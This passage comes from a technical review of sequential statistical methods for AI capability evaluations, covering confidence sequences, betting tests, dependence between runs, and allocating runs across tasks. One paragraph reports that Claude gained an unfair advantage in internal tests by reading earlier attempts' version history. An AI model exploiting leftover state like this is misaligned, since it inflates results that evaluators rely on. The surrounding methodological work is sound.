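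Robbins developed confidence sequences with Donald Darling and other collaborators in the 1960s and 1970s, long before researchers described them in terms of betting. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) extended them to many kinds of data without assuming a particular probability distribution. The guarantee for these intervals holds for any number of observations, and their widths shrink to zero as testing continues.

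The verdict rule follows directly:

- say "above" and stop when the whole interval lies above c;
- say "below" and stop when the whole interval lies below c;
- otherwise run again, or report "undecided" if the budget is exhausted.

The verdict can be wrong only if the interval leaves out the true rate, which happens with probability at most ε. After 14 straight failures, an ordinary one-sided 95% interval runs from 0% to 19.3%, while the interval from Robbins's inequality, which underlies Ding and colleagues' simpler rule, extends to 33.5%.

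With 10 successes in 100 runs, Robbins's interval is 2.9% to 22.8%, which includes 20%, so the evaluator can't decide whether the model crosses a 20% threshold. The evaluator can still report that the rate is below 25%, even if nobody had considered that threshold before the test. The guarantee applies to the true rate, not to a particular threshold, so one confidence sequence covers all thresholds at once. Gandy's boundaries and Wald's test would have to be planned separately for each threshold. Being able to change the threshold after testing could help if regulators later tighten a limit, but a developer could also use it to look for a threshold that the model passes. The report should therefore still state the threshold chosen before testing.

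An evaluator can also use these intervals without a threshold. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models and stops when the interval is narrow enough. This stopping rule suits someone who wants to publish a score, but a narrow interval can still contain the threshold.

### The price of free stopping

In the running example, the difference in how many runs each rule needs is clearest for a model that rarely succeeds. The table gives the run at which each rule returns "below" for such a model, with a 5% error bound.

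| Rule | No successes | 1 success | 2 successes | 3 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, stake everything | 14 | never | never | never |
| Betting, stake half | 26 | 33 | 40 | 47 |
| Betting, spread over 0% to 20% | 20 | 31 | 41 | 50 |
| Robbins's confidence sequence | 29 | 41 | 51 | 60 |
| Gandy's boundaries with k = 50 | 20 | 30 | 39 | 48 |
| Wald's test with a margin of 10% to 30% | 12 | 18 | 23 | 28 |

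Wald's test is by far the fastest once a model has succeeded at all, but mainly because its guarantee is weaker. It clears a model with a true rate of 25% about 15% of the time, while all the other rules keep that chance at or below 5%. With a margin of 10% to 20%, Wald's test also protects against rates just above the threshold, and it averages about 72 runs at a true rate of 10%. A betting test that happens to use the best bet for that rate needs about 82. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from the margin, and only a small part comes from the freedom to stop at any time.

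The spread-out bets are almost as fast as Gandy's boundaries here. By run 50 they have used 2.1 of the 5 percentage points allowed for a wrong "below", compared with 2.4 for Gandy's boundaries. For "above", they need three straight successes, while Gandy's boundaries need four. Robbins's confidence sequence takes 9 to 12 runs longer than Gandy's boundaries to return "below" because it covers every threshold with the same bets.

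At run 200, the betting test requires stronger evidence than a fixed test that looks only once, at the end. With spread-out bets, it needs at most 24 successes for "below" and at least 60 for "above", while the fixed test needs at most 30 and at least 50. A model with a true rate of 10% has at most 24 successes in 200 runs about 85% of the time, so the betting test returns "below" at least about that often, compared with about 99% of the time for the fixed test. But the betting test often finishes much earlier.

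Stoepker and Castro give a similar comparison for a threshold of 5% and a much stricter error bound of 0.001%. If no draw succeeds, a test with a fixed sample size needs 225 draws, Gandy's algorithm 256 and their confidence sequence 339. After Gandy's algorithm stops, the analyst can report only that the value is below 5%, whereas with the confidence sequence, further draws can narrow the estimate. On the plant-growth data, Gandy's algorithm averaged 885 draws, the confidence sequence 1,821 and Fischer and Ramdas's mixture 167. Stoepker and Castro warn against choosing a method by such figures, because these tests offer different guarantees and ran with different error bounds.

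A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary interval partly because it also covers sample sizes that an evaluator with a fixed maximum number of runs will never reach. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) point out in *Confidence Horizons* that an ordinary interval uses its whole error allowance at one sample size, while a confidence sequence spreads it over infinitely many. Their "confidence horizons" are narrower than confidence sequences because they are valid only between a chosen first look and a chosen maximum sample size. However, the guarantee is approximate and requires a large sample before the first look. The width also depends on the estimated standard deviation, which is zero if every run has failed. The interval would then shrink to the single value 0%, even after very few runs, so the method is unsuitable for concluding that a model with no successes is below the threshold.

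Gandy's boundaries are probably better for an evaluator with one threshold and no plans to extend the test, because they use slightly more of the allowance and anyone can check them in advance. A confidence sequence is worth the extra runs if another team may continue the evaluation or the threshold may change. Betting also relies on a weaker assumption than independence. It requires only that the next run's chance of success stay on the null hypothesis's side of the threshold, whatever happened in earlier runs. Repeated runs on a small set of tasks can still violate this assumption.

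## When runs are not independent

The rules described so far treat every run as independent evidence. But the 200 runs in the example are ten runs on each of 20 tasks. If a model has failed a task nine times, the evaluator learns very little from a tenth failure. How much this matters depends on which success rate the evaluator wants to estimate.

### Two success rates from the same runs

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) is a report on the statistics of AI benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). It separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed list of test items, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all the items that could have been on such a list.

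On a fixed list, each task has its own success rate, which is unknown but does not change. Suppose the rate for task 7 is 60%. If the first run on task 7 succeeds, the chance of success on the second is still 60%, so the runs are independent.

For the second question, task 7 is a random draw from a large population of tasks. A first success on it makes a second more likely, because the first suggests that the task is easy. Results that are independent when the evaluator asks about the list are therefore dependent when the evaluator asks about the population.

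The order of the runs can still mislead an evaluator who uses a fixed list. Suppose the model always solves the last five of the 20 tasks and never solves the others, so its rate on the list is 25%. An evaluator who works through the list in order sees 150 failures first. To prevent this, the evaluator can draw a task at random from the whole list before each run. Every run then has a 25% chance of success whatever happened before, and all the earlier guarantees hold for the list. The tasks don't need to have equal chances of being drawn. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes bets that correct for unequal selection probabilities, although very small probabilities require the gambler to bet less.

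According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the population of similar questions. For a dangerous capability, the population is usually what matters, because the benchmark's tasks only stand in for a hazard. The benchmark alone is enough if the developer has defined the threshold as a score on it.

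### What else runs can share

Repeating a task is only one source of dependence between runs. The table groups the main sources by how they affect the runs on a given task.

| What connects the runs | Independent, given the task? | Exchangeable? | Does the success rate drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | yes | yes | no |
| One prompt, tool set or grader | yes, for that set-up | yes | no |
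| A fault that lasts for the whole test | yes, given the fault | yes | no |
| A fault that comes and goes | no | no | yes |
| Memory carried between runs | no | no | yes, often upward |
| Prompts improved between runs | no | no | yes, upward if the work succeeds |

A shared prompt, tool set or grader raises the same question as a shared task. Sharing a prompt causes no dependence if the evaluator only wants the success rate with that prompt, but if the claim is about what the model can do with any reasonable prompt, the whole evaluation has tried only one. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of an agent (a model with software that lets it act), running each configuration five times on each of four scientific tasks. The configurations differed in the information given to the agent, its reasoning, its instructions to check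 its work, its time limit and the underlying model. On the three tasks where they could compare scores with a specialist model's, configurations explained 39.4% of the variance among completed runs. The information given to the agent mattered more than any other factor, including the choice of model.

Grading errors can matter just as much. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark on which the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. One fault was that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the faults and used less restrictive software around the model. Repeating the original test would have confirmed the wrong figure. Asking an AI grader to mark the same answer again also adds little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*,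 collected ten verdicts on each answer from seven AI graders. On the part of the benchmark they used that had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Some faults affect thousands of runs in the same way. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested how well models correct programs given different kinds of feedback. The software that ran the local models kept only the end of every long prompt, so on the largest tasks those models never received their instructions. The researchers had to redo 4,836 of 7,020 local runs. Faults in individual tasks are also common. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

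Other faults are intermittent. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the strictest limits on memory and processing power caused infrastructure errors in 5.8% of attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0. Without limits, the error rate was 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher. Anthropic has also noticed, but not formally measured, that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy. Runs made in the same hour then tend to fail together, and the order of the runs matters.

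Memory carried between runs can help a model as well as hurt it. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading what earlier attempts had left in a project's version history. This is one of the few kinds of dependence that an evaluator can prevent, by resetting the environment before every run. If prevention fails, the evaluator needs records to notice the problem. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends recording the order of the runs, the reset policy and the identity of the services involved, and warns that no single statistical method handles every form of dependence.

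### How much information 200 runs contain

A short calculation shows how repeating the same task loses information. Suppose each task in the population has its own success rate, and these rates average p. A single run on a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability p, so its result has variance v = p(1 − p). The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of this variance that comes from differences between tasks, and the rest comes from chance within a task. Two runs on the same task have the between-task part in common, so their covariance is ρv. Runs on different tasks have a covariance of zero.

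Now take the average of m runs on one task. Its variance is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

(m × v + m(m − 1) × ρv) / m² = (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the runs were independent, the variance would be v/m. Repeating the task makes the variance 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as this, and averaging over several tasks leaves the factor unchanged. The survey statistician Leslie Kish called this factor the design effect in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) notes that the average number of runs per task is a reasonable substitute for m when some tasks get more runs than others.

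Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the effective number of runs, which is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate. With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 runs give about the same precision as 36 independent runs.

Further repeats add very little. With 20 tasks and m runs on each, the effective number of runs is 20m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which approaches 20/ρ as m grows. For ρ = 0.5, the limit is 40. The first run on each task gives 20 effective runs, the next nine on each add about 16, and any number of further repeats would add fewer than four.

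At a true rate of 20%, the usual formula for 200 independent runs gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. This is too low for the population of tasks, where the correct figure is 6.6 points, and too high for the fixed list, where it is 2.0 points. The fixed-list figure is lower because differences between tasks add no uncertainty when every task gets the same number of runs.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows the same pattern in a real test. In each of two sessions, a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each. It never solved 83 of the tasks and solved ten others every time. The sessions produced 103 and 97 successes in 512 runs each, close enough to suggest a very precise measurement. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points for a session, but the variation within tasks implies only 1.01 points. If the 128 tasks were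 a random sample from a population of tasks, the formula above would give a standard error of about 3.0 points for that population. Getting nearly the same score twice is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do on other tasks.

### Correlations measured in AI agents

An intraclass correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks, GAIA (questions that take several steps of reasoning and tool use) and FRAMES (questions that require combining facts from several documents). On the full GAIA validation set, the correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On 50 FRAMES questions, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight models.

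The correlation doesn't change predictably with a better model or a harder test. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-5 had a higher correlation than the older GPT-4o (0.629 against 0.304), but on FRAMES it had a lower one (0.496 against 0.735, both with web search). An evaluator can't safely use a value measured on another model or set of tasks.

Estimates from a few runs per task can also be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs per question and fell to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the differences between tasks from how much the observed task averages vary, and with few runs much of that variation comes from chance.

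More recent results are similar. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents examined samples of financial data and decided whether returns were predictable. With three runs per sample, the correlations between runs on the same sample were 0.74, 0.59 and 0.54 for three models, assuming that all variation other than run-to-run variation comes from differences between samples. *MultiVerse* (2026) covers 12 models on 396 tool-use tasks, with three runs for each combination of model, software and task. The average success rate was 49.2%. If runs were independent at that rate, all three would succeed in 12% of combinations, but they did so in 32.9%. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, though part of it comes from differences between the models.

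The table shows what 200 runs on 20 tasks would be worth at these values.

| Source and test | Design | Correlation | 200 runs are worth | Limit with endless repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA level 3, GPT-4o | 26 questions × 64 runs | 0.304 | 54 | 66 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES, GPT-5 | 50 questions × 64 runs | 0.496 | 37 | 40 |
| *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, lowest of three models | 40 samples × 3 runs | 0.54 | 34 | 37 |
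| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | 128 tasks × 8 runs | about 0.66 | 29 | 30 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA level 1, GPT-5 | 53 questions × 64 runs | 0.774 | 25 | 26 |

Correlations can be even higher in comparisons between two conditions. In the study of feedback on computer programs, the models worked on 36 tasks, 13 times with each kind of feedback. For one model, the differences in correctness between paired runs on the same task had a correlation of 0.95, so 468 pairs gave about as much information as 38 independent pairs.

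None of these benchmarks tests dangerous capabilities, and hazardous tasks may behave differently. But long tasks often contain one step that a model either can or can't do, which would raise the correlation.

### How a sequential test breaks

The effective number of runs describes the precision of an average. A sequential test can go much further wrong, because it may stop before sampling more than one task. The Besag-Clifford rule had this problem in an earlier example, and the other rules have it too.

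Suppose the model always succeeds in 30% of possible set-ups (combinations of task, prompt, tools and grader) and never succeeds in the other 70%, so its overall success rate is 30%. The evaluator picks one set-up at random and applies Wald's test with a margin of 10% to 30%. If runs were independent, the test would have at most about a 5% chance of returning "below" at this rate. But in 70% of cases the model never succeeds in the chosen set-up, so the first 12 runs all fail and the test returns "below". With independent runs, 12 straight failures would have a probability of only 1.4%.

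Tightening the error bound from 5% to 0.1% does not help. The test then needs 28 straight failures, but a set-up that never works always produces those too, so the error rate is still 70%. The same is true of Gandy's boundaries, which need 20 failures, and Robbins's confidence sequence, which needs 29. Spreading the test over several tasks helps only if the evaluator reaches them before stopping. If the evaluator makes ten runs on each task before moving to the next, Wald's test returns "below" after two failed tasks, which happens 49% of the time.

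A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explains the failure. It concerns exchangeable runs that could continue indefinitely. Any such series behaves as if someone first drew a success rate θ at random and then made independent runs at that rate. The probability of any particular series of n results with S successes is

the average of θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ over the possible values of θ.

In the example, θ is 100% with probability 0.3 and 0% with probability 0.7. As runs accumulate, their share of successes approaches θ, the success rate of the one set-up in use. The evaluator wants p, the average of θ over all set-ups, which no number of runs with one set-up can reveal. If that set-up never works, the test's verdict that θ is below 10% is correct, but the evaluator would be wrong to conclude the same about p, which is 30%.

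The formula also shows that dependence of this kind always makes long series of failures more likely. The probability of 12 failures is the average of (1 − θ)¹², which is larger than (1 − p)¹² whenever θ varies. The all-or-nothing case is the most extreme, with ρ = 1. In a milder case, θ follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 100%, with an average of 30% and ρ = 0.5. A single task then produces 12 straight failures 36% of the time.

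A threshold test therefore needs more than exchangeability. Besag and Clifford's Markov-chain tests needed only exchangeability because their null hypothesis was a statement about it.

### Betting when the chance of success depends on the past

The first way to handle dependent runs is a betting test, which requires only a limit on the next run's chance of success given the earlier runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses one to certify multi-agent systems.

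Such a limit is a much stronger condition than a limit on the overall rate. In the all-or-nothing example, the overall rate is 30%, but after the first failure the chance of success on the next run is zero. From then on, a gambler who bets on failure wins every time, even though the null hypothesis "p is at least 20%" is true. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives perfectly dependent results as an example where the test fails.

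This repair works better for faults that come and go, but it protects only the "above" verdict. A server failure lowers the chance of success, so it can't cause a false "above". It can easily cause a false "below", because the gambler betting on "below" wins money on every failure, including those unrelated to the model's ability. For a dangerous capability, a false "below" is the worse error, so the evaluator has to find these unrelated failures and exclude them by a rule fixed in advance.

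Improving the prompt between runs creates a similar asymmetry. If the gambler who bets on success reaches 20 dollars, the evaluator can conclude that at least one prompt gave the model more than a 20% chance of success, which is usually enough to establish a capability. If the gambler who bets on failure reaches 20 dollars, the evaluator can conclude only that the chance was below 20% with at least one prompt, perhaps the weak first one. To conclude that the chance is below 20% with the final prompt, the evaluator should stop improving it, start again with one dollar, and count only the runs made after that.

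Confidence sequences need still more assumptions. Li, Chen and Huang (2026) state that the betting-based version of *AV-AIVAT*, their method for comparing poker-playing agents, is exact when the bets follow the usual rules and the expected result of each game, given the earlier games, stays constant. If the rate drifts, there is no single true rate for the interval to contain.

### Betting on task averages

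If runs depend on each other only because they share a task, the evaluator can treat each task as one observation. The gambler then bets on the task's average score, which is between 0 and 1. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand price charts, uses the same method for groups of related questions, because shuffling the questions would not make them independent.

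The runs within a task may depend on each other in any way. The method assumes only that the evaluator draws the tasks independently from the population of interest, and that the number of runs on a task does not depend on their results. If an evaluator kept running each task until the model succeeded, the average would be too high.

The wealth formula stays the same, except that Y, the share of a task's runs that succeeded, replaces the single result X. In the running example, a gambler bets against "p is at least 20%" with λ = 1, so the wealth is multiplied by 1.2 − Y after each task. The multiplier is 1.2 if the model solves the task in none of its runs, 0.7 if it solves it in half, and 0.2 if it solves it in all of them. As before, the verdict is "below" once the wealth reaches 20 dollars.

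The following results assume that any solved tasks come first.

| Results on the 20 tasks | Successes in 200 runs | Wealth after 20 tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task ever solved | 0 | 38.3 | "below", after 17 tasks |
| One task solved in half its runs | 5 | 22.4 | "below" |
| Ten tasks solved once each | 10 | 16.1 | "undecided" |
| One task solved every time | 10 | 6.4 | "undecided" |
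| Two tasks solved every time | 20 | 1.1 | "undecided" |

If the evaluator treated the 200 runs as independent, the betting test with spread-out bets would return "below" in all five cases, since it allows up to 24 successes. The two methods disagree completely in the last case. An observed rate of 10% in 200 independent runs would be strong evidence against a true rate of 20%. But if tasks are all-or-nothing and the true rate is exactly 20%, a model solves two or fewer of 20 tasks 21% of the time, so the same observed rate is weak evidence and the gambler is right to have made almost no money.

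A second gambler bets against "p is at most 20%" in the same way. With λ = 2, each task the model always solves multiplies this gambler's wealth by 2.6, and each task it never solves multiplies it by 0.6. If the model always solves the first four tasks, the verdict is "above". If it always solves ten of the 20 tasks and never solves the others, the final wealth is about 85 dollars, and the verdict is again "above".

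This protection often prevents a decision, even for safe models. Suppose a model always solves the same 5% of the tasks in the population and never solves the others. It gets "below" only if it fails all of the first 17 tasks, which happens 42% of the time. According to the study of feedback on computer programs, repeated measurements reduce the noise within each task but add no independent units. More tasks with fewer repeats would make better use of the same budget.

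### Models of the differences between tasks

An evaluator can learn more from the same results by making an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks. The beta-binomial model assumes that each task's rate comes from a beta distribution and that runs are independent given that rate. Zhang and Martinez compared it with a simpler model that treats repeated verdicts from AI graders as independent given the correct answer. The simpler model's intervals should have contained the graders' true rate of wrongly accepting answers 95% of the time, but did so in none of 42 settings. On the balanced part of the benchmark, the beta-binomial intervals contained the true value 90% of the time, which is much better but still below 95%.

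Such a model can also be used in Wald's test. With a margin of 10% to 30% and ρ = 0.5, ten failures on one task are 1.9 times as probable at the lower rate as at the upper one. If the runs were independent, they would be 12 times as probable. The test needs a ratio of 19 to return "below", which takes five tasks without a success, or 50 runs, compared with 12 runs if they were independent. The betting test on task averages needs at least 14 such tasks, even with the largest bet, because it has no margin and assumes nothing about how the rates vary.

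But the result depends on the assumed correlation being right. If the model actually always passes or always fails each task, and the true rate is 30%, it fails the first five tasks 17% of the time, so the chance of a wrong "below" is at least that high. The evaluator might estimate ρ from the same test, but if the model has never succeeded, the test provides no information about how its successes would cluster. The assumption then has to come from other models or tasks, whose correlations differ widely.

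Mixed models are a more general version of the same idea, with a random effect for each task and, if necessary, for each group of related tasks. Keller and colleagues used them on results from 22 leading language models and got more precise population estimates than simple averages gave. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. In one of NIST's examples, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logical arguments. Performance varied more between the table questions, but repeated answers to the same table question were more consistent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends including random effects for both the group and the individual question, since a group effect alone misses differences between questions in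 the same group.

Cluster-robust intervals need fewer assumptions about the shape of these differences. Their width is calculated from how much the task averages vary. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gave each model 15 tasks with five attempts per task. To compute its intervals, it repeatedly drew 15 tasks at random with replacement, keeping all five attempts at each task together. The intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as they would have been if attempts had been treated as independent.

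An ordinary cluster-robust interval is valid for one look at the end of the test. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops confidence sequences for clustered results that allow repeated looks, but their guarantee is approximate and needs many clusters, so twenty tasks may be too few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which examines small evaluations, favors a Bayesian beta-binomial model over cluster-robust standard errors when questions come in groups. Like confidence horizons, cluster-robust intervals shrink to the single value 0% when no run succeeds.

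### When there is only one cluster

All these corrections compare clusters with each other, so they need at least two. Runs on a single task show how much results vary within that task but not how much they would vary across tasks.

No method can get around this. Suppose the model always succeeds in slightly more than 20% of set-ups and never in the rest, so that "below" is wrong. If the evaluator tests only one set-up, the model fails every run almost 80% of the time, however many runs there are. To keep the chance of a wrong "below" at 5%, a rule could return that verdict in only about one in 16 of these cases, picked at random. With several set-ups drawn independently, the evaluator needs 14 with no successes, just as a fixed test needs 14 failures when runs are independent. The verdict "above" is much easier to support. If the model always succeeds in at most 20% of set-ups and never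 in the others, it succeeds on every run in two independently drawn set-ups at most 4% of the time.

An evaluation with many tasks can still have a single cluster in other respects. If all 20 tasks use one grader, one set of tools and one prompt style, the task averages don't show how the results would change with another grader or better tools. The evaluator can limit the claim to the set-up tested, or repeat part of the test with a different set-up. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) takes the second approach for AI systems that label text. It varies the task design as well as repeating the runs, and estimates the two sources of variation separately.

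Reading the records of failed runs can also reveal problems that more repeats cannot. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most often broken, and recommends writing a reference solution for each task and checking that it passes the grader. Before reporting that a dangerous capability is absent, an evaluator would learn more from one such check than from another hundred failures on the same task.

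## Dividing the runs among tasks

The 200 runs in the example could be ten runs on each of 20 tasks, one run on each of 200 tasks, or anything in between. One run on each of 200 tasks gives the best estimate of the success rate on a population of tasks, whatever the intraclass correlation ρ, because the runs are then independent. Evaluators still repeat tasks, partly because good tasks take a lot of work to make. Someone has to write a hacking challenge, build the network it runs on and check that it has a solution.

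### More tasks or more repeats

With N tasks and m runs on each, the variance of the observed success rate is

(v/N) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m),

where v = p(1 − p) is the variance of a single run. More tasks shrink the whole expression, while more repeats shrink only the second term in the brackets. Compared with one run per task, even endless repeats can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1/ρ.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The limit for the median model was 1.34, so even unlimited repeats would narrow its confidence interval by at most 14%. The largest possible narrowing for any model was 23%. Most of the models ran at a low temperature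 (the setting that controls how random their output is), and repeats might help more at a higher one.

The best split depends on what a task costs. Suppose that building and checking one task costs as much as k runs, so that the whole evaluation costs N × (k + m). For a given total cost, the variance is smallest when

m = √(k × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

If a task costs as much as ten runs, the design with 20 tasks and ten runs on each costs as much as 400 runs. The table shows what other splits would give at about the same cost. The two correlations are close to the lowest and highest values that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA.

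| Split | Total runs | Effective number of runs, ρ = 0.3 | Effective number of runs, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 tasks × 1 run | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 33 tasks × 2 runs | 66 | 51 | 38 |
| 25 tasks × 6 runs | 150 | 60 | 32 |
| 20 tasks × 10 runs | 200 | 54 | 26 |
| 8 tasks × 40 runs | 320 | 25 | 11 |

The best split is 25 tasks with six runs each for ρ = 0.3, and 33 tasks with two runs each for ρ = 0.75. If a task cost as much as 100 runs, the formula would give about 15 runs per task for ρ = 0.3 and about six for ρ = 0.75.

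Extra tasks also make a verdict more likely. In the previous section, the betting test on 20 task averages returned "below" 42% of the time for a model that always solves 5% of the tasks in the population and never solves the rest. With 33 tasks, the same test returns "below" 64% of the time, even though the evaluator makes only a third as many runs.

The formula requires ρ, and a single run per task gives no information about it. A model that succeeds in 20% of single runs might solve the same fifth of the tasks every time, or it might solve each task a fifth of the time. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. In their data, such a pilot on half of the problems predicted the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. For them, the main reason to repeat problems on their benchmark is to learn how the results vary.

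Making several variants of each task may save money, but it can also make the score much less precise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with school mathematics problems generated from templates. Across repeated samples of 100 problems from 100 different templates, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the samples instead had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the benchmark score only 51% of the time. Sharing a source matters much less in some benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, 40 tasks from two code repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Ten versions of one hacking challenge with different passwords would probably behave more like the mathematics problems.

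If the threshold refers to a fixed benchmark, the between-task term is multiplied by the share of tasks left out, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows. Once an evaluator has run every task, only repeats can add precision. Similarly, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so its plan used all the available questions before trying other prompts.

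An evaluator can run some tasks more times than others, and in principle a task with variable results should get more runs than one with constant results. But the evaluator has to estimate that variability from a few runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that, after a small pilot, errors in these estimates can make a split based on them less efficient than an equal one. For example, a task that the model fails in all three pilot runs appears to have no variability and would get no more runs, even if the model can solve it one time in ten.

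### How optstop works

AISI's tool optstop, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), determines during the evaluation how many repeats and tasks are enough. For pass/fail scores, it uses a hierarchical model, which assumes that the log-odds of success on the tasks in a group follow a normal distribution and estimates that distribution together with each task's success rate. A task whose only run failed therefore gets an estimated success rate between 0% and the group's average.

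The method is also Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before any results, and updates it to a posterior as results arrive. From the posterior it computes a credible interval, a range that contains the success rate with a stated probability (97% by default) if the prior and the statistical model are right.

Optstop stops sampling when this interval is narrower than a chosen width or has almost stopped shrinking, which it checks by fitting a line to the interval's recent widths. It applies these conditions to individual tasks to end their repeats, and to the whole group to end the evaluation. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it gives a rare success more time to appear by multiplying the interval's width by five before comparing it with the chosen width, and by requiring the fitted line to be five times flatter.

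The savings of 57% to 97% mentioned earlier come from nine settings, in which Pilditch paired each of three kinds of score with low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, ten repeats per task and a target width of 5 percentage points. All of these roughly 2,000 runs were completed, and the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Scores from the shortened evaluations differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. With pass/fail scores, which matter most for a capability threshold, the savings were 59% to 84%.

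The later runs changed the scores very little. Both scores used tasks from the same list, so comparing them does not show how close either was to the rate on a wider population of tasks.

The validation also never activated the safeguard for low success rates, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data. At a nominal success rate of 1%, the simulated runs actually succeeded 0.65% of the time. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%. With the default factor of five, it stopped after 910 runs with an estimate of 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used most of the 2,000 runs but added little accuracy.

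This experiment activated the safeguard at estimates below 10%, instead of the default 1%. It therefore shows that the safeguard helps once active, but not how reliably the default setting activates it. For example, an early estimate of 2.7% would not activate the safeguard under the default setting.

### Stopping for precision and stopping for a verdict

Pilditch distinguishes stopping when an estimate is precise enough from stopping when the evidence favors one hypothesis, and built optstop to do the first. Arviv and colleagues also list these as separate rules, along with a third that stops when more data would add little precision. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping at a precision of plus or minus 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost, while the third rule saved 44%.

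Pursuing either aim can use runs that would be unnecessary for the other. Suppose the runs are independent, the threshold is 20%, and a precision rule stops sampling when an ordinary 95% interval is 15 percentage points wide.

| Observed success rate | Precision rule | Verdict rule (Gandy's boundaries) |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% | stops after about 164 runs | says "above" after 12 runs, if seven succeeded |
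| About 22% | stops after about 117 runs | usually uses all 200 runs and ends "undecided" |

In the first case, the precision rule uses about 150 runs to estimate a rate that is clearly above the threshold. In the second, the verdict rule uses another 83 runs with little chance of reaching a verdict, since Gandy's lower bound on the average number of runs needed at a true rate of 22% is more than 2,000. The precision rule stops earlier with an interval of roughly 15% to 29%, which is useful to report but does not show whether the rate is above the threshold.

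An evaluator can combine the two by following a verdict rule but reporting "undecided" once the interval is narrow and still contains the threshold. Like a budget limit, this does not increase the chance of a wrong verdict. The reported interval should come from a confidence sequence, which remains valid after early stopping.

The safeguard in optstop can also collect hundreds of extra runs to tell a success rate of 0.5% from 1%. This is wasteful for a threshold of 20%, but worthwhile if even one success in several hundred attempts would be dangerous.

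### What a Bayesian interval guarantees after early stopping

Pilditch justifies repeated checking with the stopping rule principle. A posterior depends only on the prior and the results, so it is the same whether the evaluator planned 50 runs or stopped at 50 because the results looked convincing. If models' success rates really followed the prior distribution, 97% of the 97% credible intervals would contain the true rate, even with early stopping.

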